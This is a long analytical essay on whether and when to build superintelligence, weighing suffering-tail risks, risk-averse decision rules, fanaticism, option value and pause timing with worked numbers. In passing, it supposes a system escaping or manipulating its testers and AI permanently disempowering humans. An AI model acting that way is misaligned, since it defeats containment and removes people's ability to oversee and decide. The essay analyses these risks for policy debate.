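Step 5 of the argument is that the suffering tail should weigh heavily in deciding whether to build superintelligence. The usual way to weigh an improbable outcome is by expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. Suppose a policy has a 99% chance of leaving 1,000 people in misery and a 1% chance of leaving a million in misery. The expected number of victims is 990 + 10,000 = 10,990, and about 91% of that comes from the unlikely outcome. If the worse outcome had only 10,000 victims, it would contribute 100 out of 1,090, or about 9%.

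### Whether most expected suffering lies in the worst outcomes

Tobias Baumann, who writes about reducing future suffering, proposes a measure of how much the worst outcomes matter in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* It is the share of all expected suffering that comes from the worst 1% of possible futures by probability, with futures ranked by how much suffering they contain. Extreme outcomes might count as dominant if the worst 1% accounted for more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% for more than 80%.

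How much weight the worst outcomes deserve depends on how suffering is distributed across possible futures. A sum of many independent factors tends to follow a normal distribution, in which extremes contribute little to the average, while a product of such factors tends to follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of very large amounts. Baumann finds a lognormal distribution plausible for future suffering because factors such as the level of conflict and the spread of different values would multiply one another.

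The width of a lognormal depends on σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the quantity. The share of expected suffering in the worst 1% of futures is

Φ(σ − 2.326)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 2.326 is the value that it falls below 99% of the time. For the worst 5%, 1.645 replaces 2.326.

| σ | Suffering at which the worst 1% begins | Share in the worst 1% | Share in the worst 5% |
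|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times the median | 9% | 26% |
| 2 | 105 times the median | 37% | 64% |
| 3 | About 1,070 times the median | 75% | 91% |

Extreme outcomes therefore dominate by Baumann's first threshold when σ is above about 2.3, and by his second when σ is above about 2.5.

Nobody has measured σ for future suffering, so Baumann looks at other harms. Deaths in wars and damage from natural disasters both have heavy tails, which supports some focus on the worst cases. But people rarely plan for an earthquake that kills half the population, and police forces spend much but not all of their budgets on the worst crimes. Baumann considers several reasons why future suffering might be more concentrated in the worst cases than these harms are, such as that most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, and that threats between powerful agents could produce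 extreme amounts. He finds these reasons fairly weak, since war deaths also range over many orders of magnitude and large-scale threats will very probably not be carried out. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

One of his remarks suggests a stronger conclusion. He is unsure whether expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude across different states of the world. If 95% of the probability lay within a range that wide, σ would be about 3.5 and the worst 1% would account for 88% of expected suffering. With a range of three orders of magnitude, the worst 1% would account for 29%.

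The share also depends on which uncertainties one includes. Nobody knows how large the universe is or whether we live in a simulation, and these unknowns alone could make the possible totals of suffering extremely unequal. Baumann prefers to compare the states that civilisation might settle into, using the amount of suffering we would expect from each given what we know now. He thinks extremes are more likely to dominate if one compares actual totals instead.

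### How permanence and scale widen the spread

Permanence and scale matter here because they multiply. The total suffering in a future is roughly its severity (the suffering in an average star system in an average year) times the number of systems times the number of years. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if the three factors are independent, their variances add up:

σ² = σ²(severity) + σ²(scale) + σ²(duration)

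Suppose that severity has a σ of 1. If we knew the civilisation's size and duration, the worst 1% of futures would hold 9% of expected suffering. Adding uncertainty about size with a σ of 2 raises the total σ to √5, or about 2.24, and the share to 46%. Adding the same uncertainty about duration raises the total σ to 3 and the share to 75%. A σ of 2 is modest for duration, since it implies a 95% chance that the true figure is within a factor of about 50 of the median, while possible regimes range from a dictatorship that lasts ten years to an institution that lasts a trillion years.

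The factors may not be independent. If superintelligence makes both lasting lock-in and expansion into space more likely, the largest civilisations will also tend to last longest. A correlation of 0.5 between the logarithms of scale and duration would raise σ to 3.6 and the share to 90%. If large civilisations instead tended to destroy themselves sooner, the correlation would be negative, and a value of −0.5 would lower the share to 46%.

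These figures are only illustrations, because a lognormal has no upper limit, while physics presumably limits the suffering in any future. But they show that someone can accept Baumann's moderate view of bad outcomes in general and still expect the tail to dominate here, if steps 1 and 2 are right about how much scale and duration can vary.

### Why a fat tail may contain many scenarios

The Center for Reducing Suffering replied to Baumann's essay in *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks*. It accepts for the sake of argument that the tail is fat, but denies that people should therefore concentrate on a few scenarios. It compares future suffering with money. In 2019, the top 1% of earners in the United States received only about 6% of all income, and the top 20% received half. Wealth was more concentrated. In 2007, the richest 1% of Americans owned 35% of it and the next 4% owned another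 27%, which is close to a lognormal distribution with a σ of 2.

Even if a small share of causes produces most future suffering, those causes can be numerous and varied. The richest 1% of Americans, for example, are more than three million people who made their money in many different industries. Word frequencies are even more unequal. In a standard collection of American texts, 135 words, or 0.27% of the vocabulary, account for half of all the words used. If future suffering were distributed like this, preventing half of it would still mean dealing with 135 causes. The Center for Reducing Suffering adds that people may be wrong about which causes are worst, so broad measures, such as persuading more people to care about suffering, could achieve more than focusing on one scenario.

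This objection is stronger against narrow projects than against step 5. A ban on superintelligence would block every route to vast suffering that runs through superintelligence, including routes nobody has thought of. It would not block other routes, so if many of the 135 causes could arise in a human-only future, it would address fewer of them than it seems to.

### How values change the sum

For anyone who also values happiness, expected suffering is only part of the calculation. Some supporters of pausing AI reason as follows. Call the value of a future without superintelligence zero. Superintelligence built by 2034 has a 50% chance of going well, but if people spend the time until 2100 on safety research, the chance rises to 70%. A good outcome is worth 10²⁶ dollars, the yearly output of a trillion Earths. In a bad one, humanity dies out, which costs 10¹⁸ dollars: a trillion future lives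 at a million dollars each. For superintelligence in 2100, the expected value is

0.7 × 10²⁶ − 0.3 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 7 × 10²⁵

The figure for 2034 is 5 × 10²⁵, so delaying is better than rushing. But both figures are far above zero, so this reasoning also supports building superintelligence eventually rather than never. The possible loss hardly affects the result because it contributes about 230 million times less than the possible gain.

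Now suppose that the bad outcome is a future of vast suffering, as terrible as the good one is wonderful, with a value of −10²⁶. The sum falls to 4 × 10²⁵ but remains positive. If a person counts suffering *w* times as heavily as happiness, it becomes

(0.7 − 0.3*w*) × 10²⁶

which turns negative when *w* exceeds 7/3, or about 2.3. For superintelligence in 2034, with even odds, any extra weight on suffering is enough.

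These numbers apply only if every failure leads to vast suffering. Most people who worry about AI think extinction is the more likely failure, and extinction has a value close to zero on this scale. As extinction makes up a larger share of the failures, the weight on suffering needed to bring the sum down to zero rises quickly.

| Chance of a good future | Chance of vast suffering | Chance of extinction | Weight on suffering at which the sum is zero |
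|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 10% | 20% | 7 |
| 70% | 1% | 29% | 70 |
| 70% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 700 |

Someone could reach a weight of 2.3 without a suffering-focused view, by thinking that the worst pain is more than twice as intense as the greatest pleasure. A weight of 700 is much harder to justify that way. People who think creating happy lives is neutral can leave out most of the 10²⁶ gain, and then even a small chance of vast suffering may determine their conclusion. For those who think nothing can outweigh extreme suffering, *w* is effectively infinite.

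Setting the value of a human-only future at zero also assumes step 4. If that future had a 10% chance of the same vast suffering and superintelligence had a 30% chance, superintelligence would remain the better choice up to a weight of 3.5 on suffering. If both had a 30% chance, superintelligence would be the better choice at any weight.

### The good tail is also permanent and vast

A happy civilisation could last as long and spread as far as a cruel one. Let *V* be the value of a permanent, vast and happy future, *p* its probability and *q* the probability of an equally large miserable one. The expected value is then

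*V*(*p* − *wq*)

Making the future a thousand times larger or longer multiplies this by a thousand but cannot change its sign. Steps 1 to 3 raise the stakes without showing whether superintelligence is a good bet. Baumann notes that his analysis applies equally to future value. If happiness were also lognormal with a σ of 3, the best 1% of futures would hold 75% of expected happiness.

There is some reason to think *p* is larger than *q*. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson (2026) argues that a future civilisation is more likely to want its descendants to be happy than miserable, and that advanced technology would make it much more likely than not to succeed. This argument is most convincing for the civilisation's own citizens and weaker for farmed animals, or for worker programs whose pain nobody notices, because their well-being may not be anyone's aim.

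So supporters of step 5 have to explain why the bad tail should count for more than an equally large and more probable good one. They could give suffering extra weight, or argue that it can be reasonable to choose cautiously even for someone who counts happiness and suffering equally.

### What a risk-averse person should choose

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, the philosopher Pettigrew (2022) introduces cautious choice with the example of a birdwatcher called Sheila. She is certain to see 49 new species at one nature reserve. At another, she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same amount of pleasure, so the second reserve has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. Yet it seems rational for her to choose the first.

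A reader of *longtermism risk and extinction*, a shorter version of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, offered a simpler explanation: if Sheila saw no birds, she would also regret her choice. Adding that regret to the calculation makes the first reserve better by ordinary expected value. Pettigrew instead adopts a rule by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which an outcome's weight depends on its rank as well as its probability:

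weight = R(chance of doing at least this well) − R(chance of doing better)

The function R describes the person's attitude to risk. If R(x) = x, the weights are the ordinary probabilities. If R(x) = xᵏ with *k* greater than 1, bad outcomes get more weight and good ones get less. For someone with *k* = 1.5, the 50% chance of 100 species is worth 0.5^1.5 × 100, or about 35 species, so the certain 49 is much better.

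Pettigrew applies this rule to humanity's survival. A donor can do nothing, give to a Happy Future Fund that lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or give to a Quiet End Foundation that raises the chance of a painless extinction by the same amount. The model has four possible futures, and one unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of pleasure.

| Future | Utility | Probability if the donor does nothing | Contribution to expected utility | Weight at *k* = 1.5 | Risk-weighted contribution |
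|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: 10 billion people flourish for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | +10¹⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ | +3.2 × 10¹¹ |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | +10¹¹ | 0.985 | +10¹¹ |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | +100 | 0.015 | +150 |
| Long and miserable: 10 billion people suffer for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −10¹² | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.5 × 10¹² |

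By ordinary expected utility, the long happy future is a hundred times as important as the long miserable one, and the Happy Future Fund is the best choice. A donation there adds about a billion units, compared with around 7,000 years of life from saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness. At *k* = 1.5, the happy future's weight is 1/316 of its probability, while the miserable future's weight is 1.5 times its probability. The total falls to about −1.1 × 10¹², and the cautious donor should give to the Quiet End Foundation.

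Pettigrew also argues that even people who don't mind risk should choose this way when their decision affects others. For example, a mountaineer might be leading seven companions on one rope. All eight value the summit equally and fear injury equally, but three would rather turn back than risk a fall. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because the more cautious members of a group deserve extra weight when a choice could harm them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too.

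The recommendation holds at *k* = 1.5 and above whatever the initial probability of extinction. Counting digital minds and animals either leaves it unchanged or strengthens it, and Pettigrew points out that the lives of farmed animals have become worse as human lives have improved. But a person with *k* = 1.5 would switch to the Happy Future Fund if art and knowledge made the long happy future more than about two and a half times as good, or if the long miserable future had a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten. Pettigrew is agnostic about whether to accept the conclusion or treat it as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong.

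### What caution implies for superintelligence

Following the same rule could mean forgoing superintelligence without ending humanity, because a small, tolerable human-only future would also avoid both extremes.

Whether it does so depends on how likely the good outcome is. In the earlier example with a 70% chance of a good future and a 30% chance of an equally large miserable one, the risk-weighted value is proportional to

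2 × 0.7ᵏ − 1

This turns negative when *k* exceeds about 1.94. But if the chance of vast suffering is 1% and the other 29% is extinction, *k* has to be about 7.4. That is much more cautious than Buchak considers reasonable. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) reports her suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. That corresponds to a *k* of about 2.6. At that limit, with a 70% chance of a good future, the chance of vast suffering would have to be about 18% before the rule advised against superintelligence.

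The rule has such a large effect in Pettigrew's model because the model gives the good future a very low probability. Raising a probability of one in 100,000 to the power of 1.5 reduces it to about one in 32 million, while a probability of 70% only falls to 59%. The argument from risk aversion is therefore much stronger for people who think a flourishing superintelligent civilisation is very unlikely than for people who think it is the most probable result.

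### Replies to Pettigrew

Even someone who accepts the rule may have a better option than ending humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest working directly on the causes of a long miserable future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If two projects reduced the chance of misery equally, one that made happy or middling futures more likely would be better than one that made extinction more likely, whatever one's attitude to risk. Similarly, a project that made superintelligence less likely to cause vast suffering would be better than a ban that reduced the risk by the same amount, provided the futures the project made possible were better than human-only ones.

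Their other practical reply is that trying to bring about extinction could make misery more likely. People are unlikely to choose to stop having children, so a campaign for extinction would probably have to rely on war, engineered diseases or dangerous AI, any of which could leave survivors in a worse world. A ban on superintelligence is far less violent, but a world authority powerful enough to enforce it might also come under the control of people who would misuse it.

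Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that people should adopt the risk attitudes of those they affect. If it seems right for the mountaineer to turn back, they think this is more naturally explained by a duty not to expose people to serious risks without their consent than by giving extra weight to the cautious, though they do not claim that such a duty exists. And for future people, the principle can contradict itself. Suppose a woman could have a child in her twenties, who would have a 50% chance of a very happy life and a 50% chance of a very unhappy one, and would grow up cautious. If she waited until her thirties, she would have a different child, who would certainly have a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The principle implies that if she has the first child, she should have waited, because that child is cautious, and that if she waits, she should have had the first child,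 because the second loves risk.

Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion by asking how to combine many people's attitudes to risk. One method adds up everyone's welfare in each possible future and then applies caution to the totals. The other evaluates the gamble for each person, using that person's own attitude to risk, and then combines the results. Only the second method respects individuals, but it fails when a choice affects who will exist, because someone who exists in only one of the four futures does not face a gamble across all four. Building superintelligence would also affect which people and other minds exist, so the same objection applies. The objection does not affect Pettigrew's first argument, in which donors follow their own attitudes to risk.

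Strangely, the rule can also rank waiting below acting now even when waiting might open up a useful option. In an example from Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, there is a 30% chance that civilisations on two planets will both become dystopias and a 70% chance that they will both become utopias. A person with *k* = 2 would reject this gamble on either planet. Humanity could end itself now, or first wait to see whether it can develop the technology to reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation there, with a 50% chance of success. Waiting would therefore give humanity a chance to stop the other planet's gamble too. Yet on a scale where a utopia is worth 100 and a dystopia −100, acting now scores −2 and waiting scores −15.5. Anyone who relies on this rule to oppose superintelligence may therefore lose part of the usual case for delay, that it keeps options open.

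### Whether tiny probabilities distort the decision

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for $100 and promises to repay it tomorrow with an infinite sum. The promise is almost certainly false, but if there is any chance that it is true, handing over the money has the higher expected value. "Fanaticism" is philosophers' term for the view that a large enough prize or threat can make even the tiniest probability decisive. The case for human-only futures can be accused of fanaticism if it rests only on the size of the worst outcomes. By that reasoning, a one-in-30-million chance of suffering across the galaxies is at least as bad as the certainty of a million-year tyranny on Earth.

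The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that the chance of an s-risk is too large to ignore, mainly because vast suffering could come about in many separate ways. Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, civilisations could still farm animals on a cosmic scale or live under permanent dictatorships. Ten independent routes with a probability of 0.1% each give a combined chance of about 1%, and a hundred give about 9.5%. The essay adds that cruelty, indifference and nature have already caused mass suffering, and could cause more with new technology and larger populations.

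The familiar mechanisms are the stronger part of this reply because they are documented. The arithmetic is weaker because it assumes that the routes are independent, and many of them share a condition. If every route required large-scale settlement of space, and that had a 5% chance of happening, the combined probability could not exceed 5%, however many routes there were.

The probability that a particular decision makes a difference also matters. An agreement between the governments that host the leading AI companies could plausibly change the chance of superintelligence by many percentage points, while one person's donation might change it by less than one in a billion. The charge of fanaticism is therefore more serious against individuals who devote their lives to preventing the worst outcomes than against governments that take those outcomes into account.

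One of the two main ways to avoid fanaticism altogether is to ignore all probabilities below some threshold. A threshold of one in a million, for example, would exclude Pettigrew's long miserable future from the calculation but keep the long happy one. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, whichever side uses it, and the result can depend on how finely one divides the risks. A one-in-a-million danger might count as a single risk but be ignored if it is divided into ten smaller ones.

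The other option is to cap how good or bad any outcome can be. Each extra victim would then matter less as the total badness approached the cap, so a future with 10²⁶ victims might count as hardly worse than one with 10²⁵. Many people with suffering-focused views would find that unacceptable, since the additional victims suffer just as much as the others.

Worrying about a specific terrible scenario can also distract people from others they have not thought of. In a footnote, Baumann credits Magnus Vinding with the point that someone can believe the worst outcomes dominate and still reject wagers on particular scenarios in favor of measures that would help in many scenarios.

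### Whether the future has an expected value at all

All the calculations so far assume that the probability-weighted values add up to a definite number. Wilkinson argues that they may not. The standard example of this problem is the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series

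1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

Added in this order, the series comes to about 0.69. Taking two negative terms after each positive one gives half that, and other orders can give any total. Nothing in the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value. It therefore can't be compared with anything, even itself, by expected value alone.

Wilkinson thinks the real future could be similar. His model begins at some distant date after which all specific predictions run out. Life by then exists in clusters so far apart that no disaster can strike them all. Each cluster has some chance of dying out and at least as great a chance of founding another one. Nobody knows whether the average year in a cluster will be good or bad. The total value *v* then behaves roughly like a distribution with probability density

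p(*v*) = a / (*b* + |*v*|√|*v*|)

where *a* and *b* are positive constants. Very large totals are improbable, but not improbable enough. In the tails, a total a hundred times as large is only about ten times less likely to be exceeded. Each hundredfold step outwards therefore adds about ten times as much to the sum as the step before. The good side adds up to infinity, the bad side to minus infinity, and the difference between them is undefined. This remains true if happy futures are much more likely than miserable ones.

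On the standard model of cosmology, settlers from Earth can reach only a finite number of galaxies, so life cannot keep spreading without limit. This does not remove Wilkinson's problem, which requires only some probability above zero that the standard model is wrong and his is right. Combining even a tiny chance of a gamble with undefined value with anything else leaves the value of the whole mixture undefined. The problem therefore depends on tiny probabilities, and anyone willing to ignore those can ignore it.

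Forgoing superintelligence would not avoid the problem, since humans might also spread through space without it. If the problem is real, expected value cannot rank the two paths, so it supports neither the people who want to build superintelligence for its enormous benefits nor those who fear its enormous harms. Wilkinson notes that risk-averse rules can sometimes give a definite answer where expected value gives none, which would be an unexpected argument for those rules.

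He prefers to repair expected value theory. His method lines up the outcomes of two options from worst to best and compares them at each percentile, starting in the middle and moving towards both ends at the same speed. It gives sensible answers in simple cases, such as ranking a future with better odds of happiness above one with worse odds. But it also implies that, if the future is more likely to be happy than miserable, even the slightest improvement in those odds is worth more than any finite benefit to people alive now. If the future is more likely to be miserable, the method ranks doing nothing above preventing extinction.

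## What irreversibility adds to the case for waiting

People who oppose superintelligence often double count some of the harm by treating its irreversibility as a separate reason not to build it, on top of the suffering it might cause. A future's total suffering already depends on how long it lasts, and a future that nobody can escape is worse mainly because it lasts longer. Suppose one tyranny is certain to last 100 years because nobody can remove it, while another has a 1% chance of falling each year and so lasts 100 years on average. If life is equally bad under both, the expected suffering is the same. Living without hope may make the first one worse, but it would do so by making the suffering more severe.

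Irreversibility adds a separate reason to wait when people might learn something after they choose. They can correct a reversible decision after discovering it was a mistake, but what they learn can improve an irreversible decision only if they learn it beforehand. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that keeps other choices open while people learn more.

### Option value in environmental economics

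The idea comes from economists who studied whether to develop wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974) showed that the prospect of learning more strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible project.

Suppose a government can dam a wild valley now or decide in ten years. Damming it now would bring a gain of 5 over the first decade. After that, there is a 70% chance that the dam will bring a further gain of 20, and a 30% chance that it will cause a loss of 40 because the valley was worth more untouched. The expected later gain is 14 − 12 = 2, so damming now is worth 7, and a government that looked only at averages would go ahead. But if it will know in ten years which case is true, it can wait and build only in the good one, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 20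 = 14.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi, 1985) derives a general rule for such choices. Leaving aside discounting, the government should dam now only if the immediate gain exceeds the probability of a mistake times the resulting loss. Here that product is 0.3 × 40 = 12, so a gain of 5 is too small. A gain of 15 would be enough, because damming now would then be worth 17.

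The rule therefore permits some irreversible projects, as Fisher and Hanemann (1985) emphasise in *Quasi-Option Value*. They also warn against adding option value to the total as a separate benefit. An analyst who has allowed for what people will learn and how they will respond has already included it.

According to the OECD, option value also requires uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to gather new information. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, adds that the investor must be able to delay. A country whose rival is about to build superintelligence can't prevent its arrival by postponing its own project. Option value doesn't require risk aversion, however. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, show that the irreversibility effect is distinct from risk aversion, so even someone who judges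 gambles only by their expected value can have reason to wait.

### A two-stage example

Suppose there is a 60% chance that superintelligence would lead to a good future worth +100, and a 40% chance that it would lead to a bad one worth −150. A human-only future counts as zero. The expected value of building now is

0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0

If people wait until they know which future superintelligence would bring, they will build it only in the good case:

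0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

Waiting is therefore worth 60, minus any losses from the delay. If they learned nothing while they waited, they would face the same gamble later and would still have taken those losses.

The +100 and −150 already include how long each future would last. If building were reversible, so that people could recognise a bad superintelligence and switch it off before it did any harm, building now would also be worth 60, and waiting would have no advantage.

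Perfect knowledge is unlikely. If a test identifies both kinds of superintelligence correctly with probability *r*, waiting for its result is worth 60(2*r* − 1), which is 48 at 90% accuracy but only 12 at 60%. Waiting also has value only if the result could change the decision. If the chance of a good future were 90%, building now would be worth 75. Building would still have a positive expected value after an unfavourable result from a test with 80% accuracy, so waiting for that test would be pointless.

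People who give suffering extra weight need a more accurate test before they can build. If they count the bad future *w* times as heavily, a favourable result justifies building only if the test's accuracy exceeds *w*/(1 + *w*). That threshold is 87.5% for a weight of 7 and 98.6% for a weight of 70. Until such a test exists, they should keep waiting.

Forgoing superintelligence is worth zero in this example, so option value favours delaying it over forgoing it. A permanent ban would also be irreversible, and it would give up the chance of gaining 60. If someone opposes superintelligence because people should not make irreversible choices under uncertainty, they also have a reason to oppose a permanent ban.

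### When the good future counts for nothing

On a strict suffering-focused view, creating happy lives is no gain, so the +100 becomes zero. If the good future and the human-only future both contain no suffering, building now is worth −60, while forgoing and waiting are both worth zero. Someone with this view would have no reason to build superintelligence even after learning that it would be good.

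The choice then depends only on expected suffering, and the option to build has value only if building could reduce that suffering. The table shows the expected suffering from each policy, so lower numbers are better. The bad superintelligent future always contains 150 units of suffering and still has a 40% probability.

| Suffering in a human-only future | Suffering in the good superintelligent future | Forgo | Build now | Wait and learn |
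|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 63 | 11 |
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 78 | 20 |

In the second row, a good superintelligence would relieve suffering that humans alone would not, so waiting to learn is better than forgoing superintelligence. In the third, the good future is mostly happy but so large that its unhappy minority suffers more in total than everyone in the human-only future. People who cared only about suffering would therefore never build superintelligence, whatever they learned.

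Tomasik estimates a 70% chance that human expansion into space would increase suffering, which suggests that the third row is more realistic than the second. Expansion might instead reduce suffering through what David Pearce calls "cosmic rescue missions", in which probes would relieve the suffering of wild animals on other planets. Tomasik replies that most ways expansion could reduce suffering seem to have counterparts that would increase it at least as much. Even so, a 30% chance that expansion would reduce suffering would give the option some value, if people could find out in advance which case was true.

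### Whether people can learn without building

In the two-stage example, information arrives with time. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only the project itself can produce the information. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field off the California coast is worth exploiting. By contrast, biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. Dependent learning strengthens the case for doing at least some building.

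Some learning about superintelligence may depend on developing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects a "safety windfall" once a system capable of full AGI exists, because researchers could then study the actual system and use its abilities to speed up their work. He imagines a few weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress and then diminishing returns. In many scenarios, he prefers to reach that point quickly and then pause briefly before deployment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a more extreme view, that people should solve alignment first and leave most other problems to an aligned superintelligence.

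Bostrom's strategy resembles drilling an exploratory well, provided developers can study a finished system without releasing it, because deployment would then be the irreversible step. If the system could escape or manipulate its testers, building it would already be irreversible. The strategy therefore depends on containment working before researchers have learned from the system.

Independent learning could provide much of the information that matters to people with suffering-focused views. Philosophers and neuroscientists can study which minds can suffer, and alignment researchers can work with weaker AI. But neither kind of research would show how the people who controlled a superintelligence would use it centuries later. A test might show that a system obeys its owners, but not whether they will become cruel, so people could never fully learn from it which future they would get.

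### Whether later decision-makers would use the option well

Option value also appears in debates about human extinction. MacAskill has argued that people who are unsure what is valuable should keep humanity alive so that better-informed descendants can decide. Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, apply this argument to the decision whether to colonise space. They agree that survival preserves the option not to colonise, but consider that option only moderately valuable.

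Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that descendants could make good use of the option not to colonise space only if they were wise, unselfish and coordinated enough to stop every group from leaving. People like that would probably treat others fairly well even if they did colonise space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect most of the harm to come from futures under indifferent or malicious agents, who would make a worse decision than people today. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% confidence interval from −0.9 to 0.9, and the option is worth 0.07. If that value were normally distributed around zero, the option could be worth at most about 0.22, which would require avoiding every bad future. Their figure is roughly a third of that.

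In a passage reproduced in the 2023 forum post *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, Lukas Gloor similarly argues that if careful altruists end up controlling the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. He still gives the option value argument some weight, partly because later generations might discover considerations that change which risks seem most important. Anthony DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, adds that before settlers finish reflecting, they might spread too far apart to coordinate, and that AI might permanently disempower the humans who were supposed to decide.

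These criticisms are less damaging to the case for delaying superintelligence. They describe people who try to correct a bad future after losing control of it, whereas a delay leaves the decision with people who still have control. The critics' point that nobody in the worst futures could use the option to change course is a reason to learn more before building. But this argument holds only if society stays reasonably free during the delay, because a dictator who took power would then decide whether to build.

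Even in a free society, later decision-makers may have different values. A commenter on the 2023 post points out that option value is most convincing when one's own future self will choose, and that humanity is "a very different agent". Human-controlled futures might accept enormous suffering for greater happiness, or punish dissenters severely. Another commenter notes that keeping options open also creates "option disvalue", because one of the options is to do something terrible.

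The two-stage example can include this danger if we assume that people who learn superintelligence would be bad still have a 10% chance of building it. The value of waiting then falls from 60 to 54, which is still much better than forgoing. On a strict suffering-focused view, if the other futures contain no suffering, waiting is worth −6 and forgoing is worth zero. Someone with that view might prefer to deny later generations the choice. But few bans last for centuries, so later generations would probably get to decide anyway.

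The victims would have little say in any of this. *The expected value of the long term future* quotes the observation that "not everyone enjoys option value", and that those who suffer are less likely to have it. Farmed animals and conscious programs would depend on whether the people who held the option cared about them.

### How long to wait if only existing people count

Bostrom's paper gives the most detailed recent analysis of how long to wait, but it considers only the interests of people alive today. It sets aside future generations and digital minds, who would be almost all the possible victims of vast suffering. Its results show what these living people would lose from delay, so they cannot settle step 5.

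Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if it succeeds in rejuvenating them. Building it at once increases life expectancy as long as the risk *x* that it kills everyone satisfies

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means any risk below about 97%.

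That model compares building now with never building. Once delay can make superintelligence safer, a simplified calculation shows the trade-off. Let *m* be a person's yearly chance of dying without superintelligence, *P* the chance that building it now would kill everyone, and *s* the proportion by which research reduces *P* each year. Waiting is worthwhile roughly as long as

*sP* > *m*(1 − *P*)

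With *m* at 2.5% and *s* at 10%, people should build once the risk has fallen to 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes about nine years. In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best wait is also usually less than ten years, except when the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. Discounting future years of life can lengthen the wait, as can aversion to gambling with one's remaining years.

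The answer changes greatly for someone who cares more about humanity's survival than about individual lifespans. In that case, *m* is the yearly chance that humanity dies out from other causes. If that chance is 0.1%, waiting is best until the risk from superintelligence is about 1%, which takes about 37 years from the same starting point. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with the other risks, and to increase it otherwise. Someone concerned with vast suffering could use the same formula, with *m* as the yearly chance that a human-only future becomes permanently terrible, if that disaster were as bad as one caused by superintelligence and a good superintelligence would prevent it.

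Bostrom also models safety tests that developers repeat as their system improves. The system starts at an unknown risk level, one of seven between 1% and 99%. It fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk, so a very dangerous system tends to fail repeatedly, but the tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. The best policy is to launch early if the results are good and keep working if they are bad. Being able to wait therefore has option value, though Bostrom notes that this depends on decision-makers being willing to respond to the results. For people who give suffering great weight, passing tests that detect only obvious danger would rarely justify launching.

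In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematical statistician Olle Häggström describes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the models do not on their own imply any particular policy, partly because nobody has full control over the timing.

### Whether a real pause would keep options open

Bostrom lists several ways a pause might fail to preserve the options that justify it. A temporary pause might gradually become a permanent ban, or enforcing it might require a control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. If hardware and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might advance suddenly when it ended. In an extreme case, people might be able to run superintelligence on ordinary consumer machines, and no government could control who built it.

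A pause could also move development to less careful groups. Suppose there is a 20% chance that such a group builds superintelligence during the wait, with only a 40% chance of a good future. In the two-stage example, the value of waiting becomes

0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × (0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 150) = 38

Waiting is still better than building now. But if the chance of losing the race rose to 60%, waiting would be worth −6. The case for a pause therefore depends on enforcement as well as on how much people would learn.

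In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding doubts that any realistic pause would clearly be beneficial, whether one focuses on suffering or holds almost any other impartial view. Vinding does not oppose campaigning for a pause, but thinks other work would probably reduce future suffering more, such as researching how to avoid the worst outcomes from AI and persuading more people to prioritize preventing s-risks.

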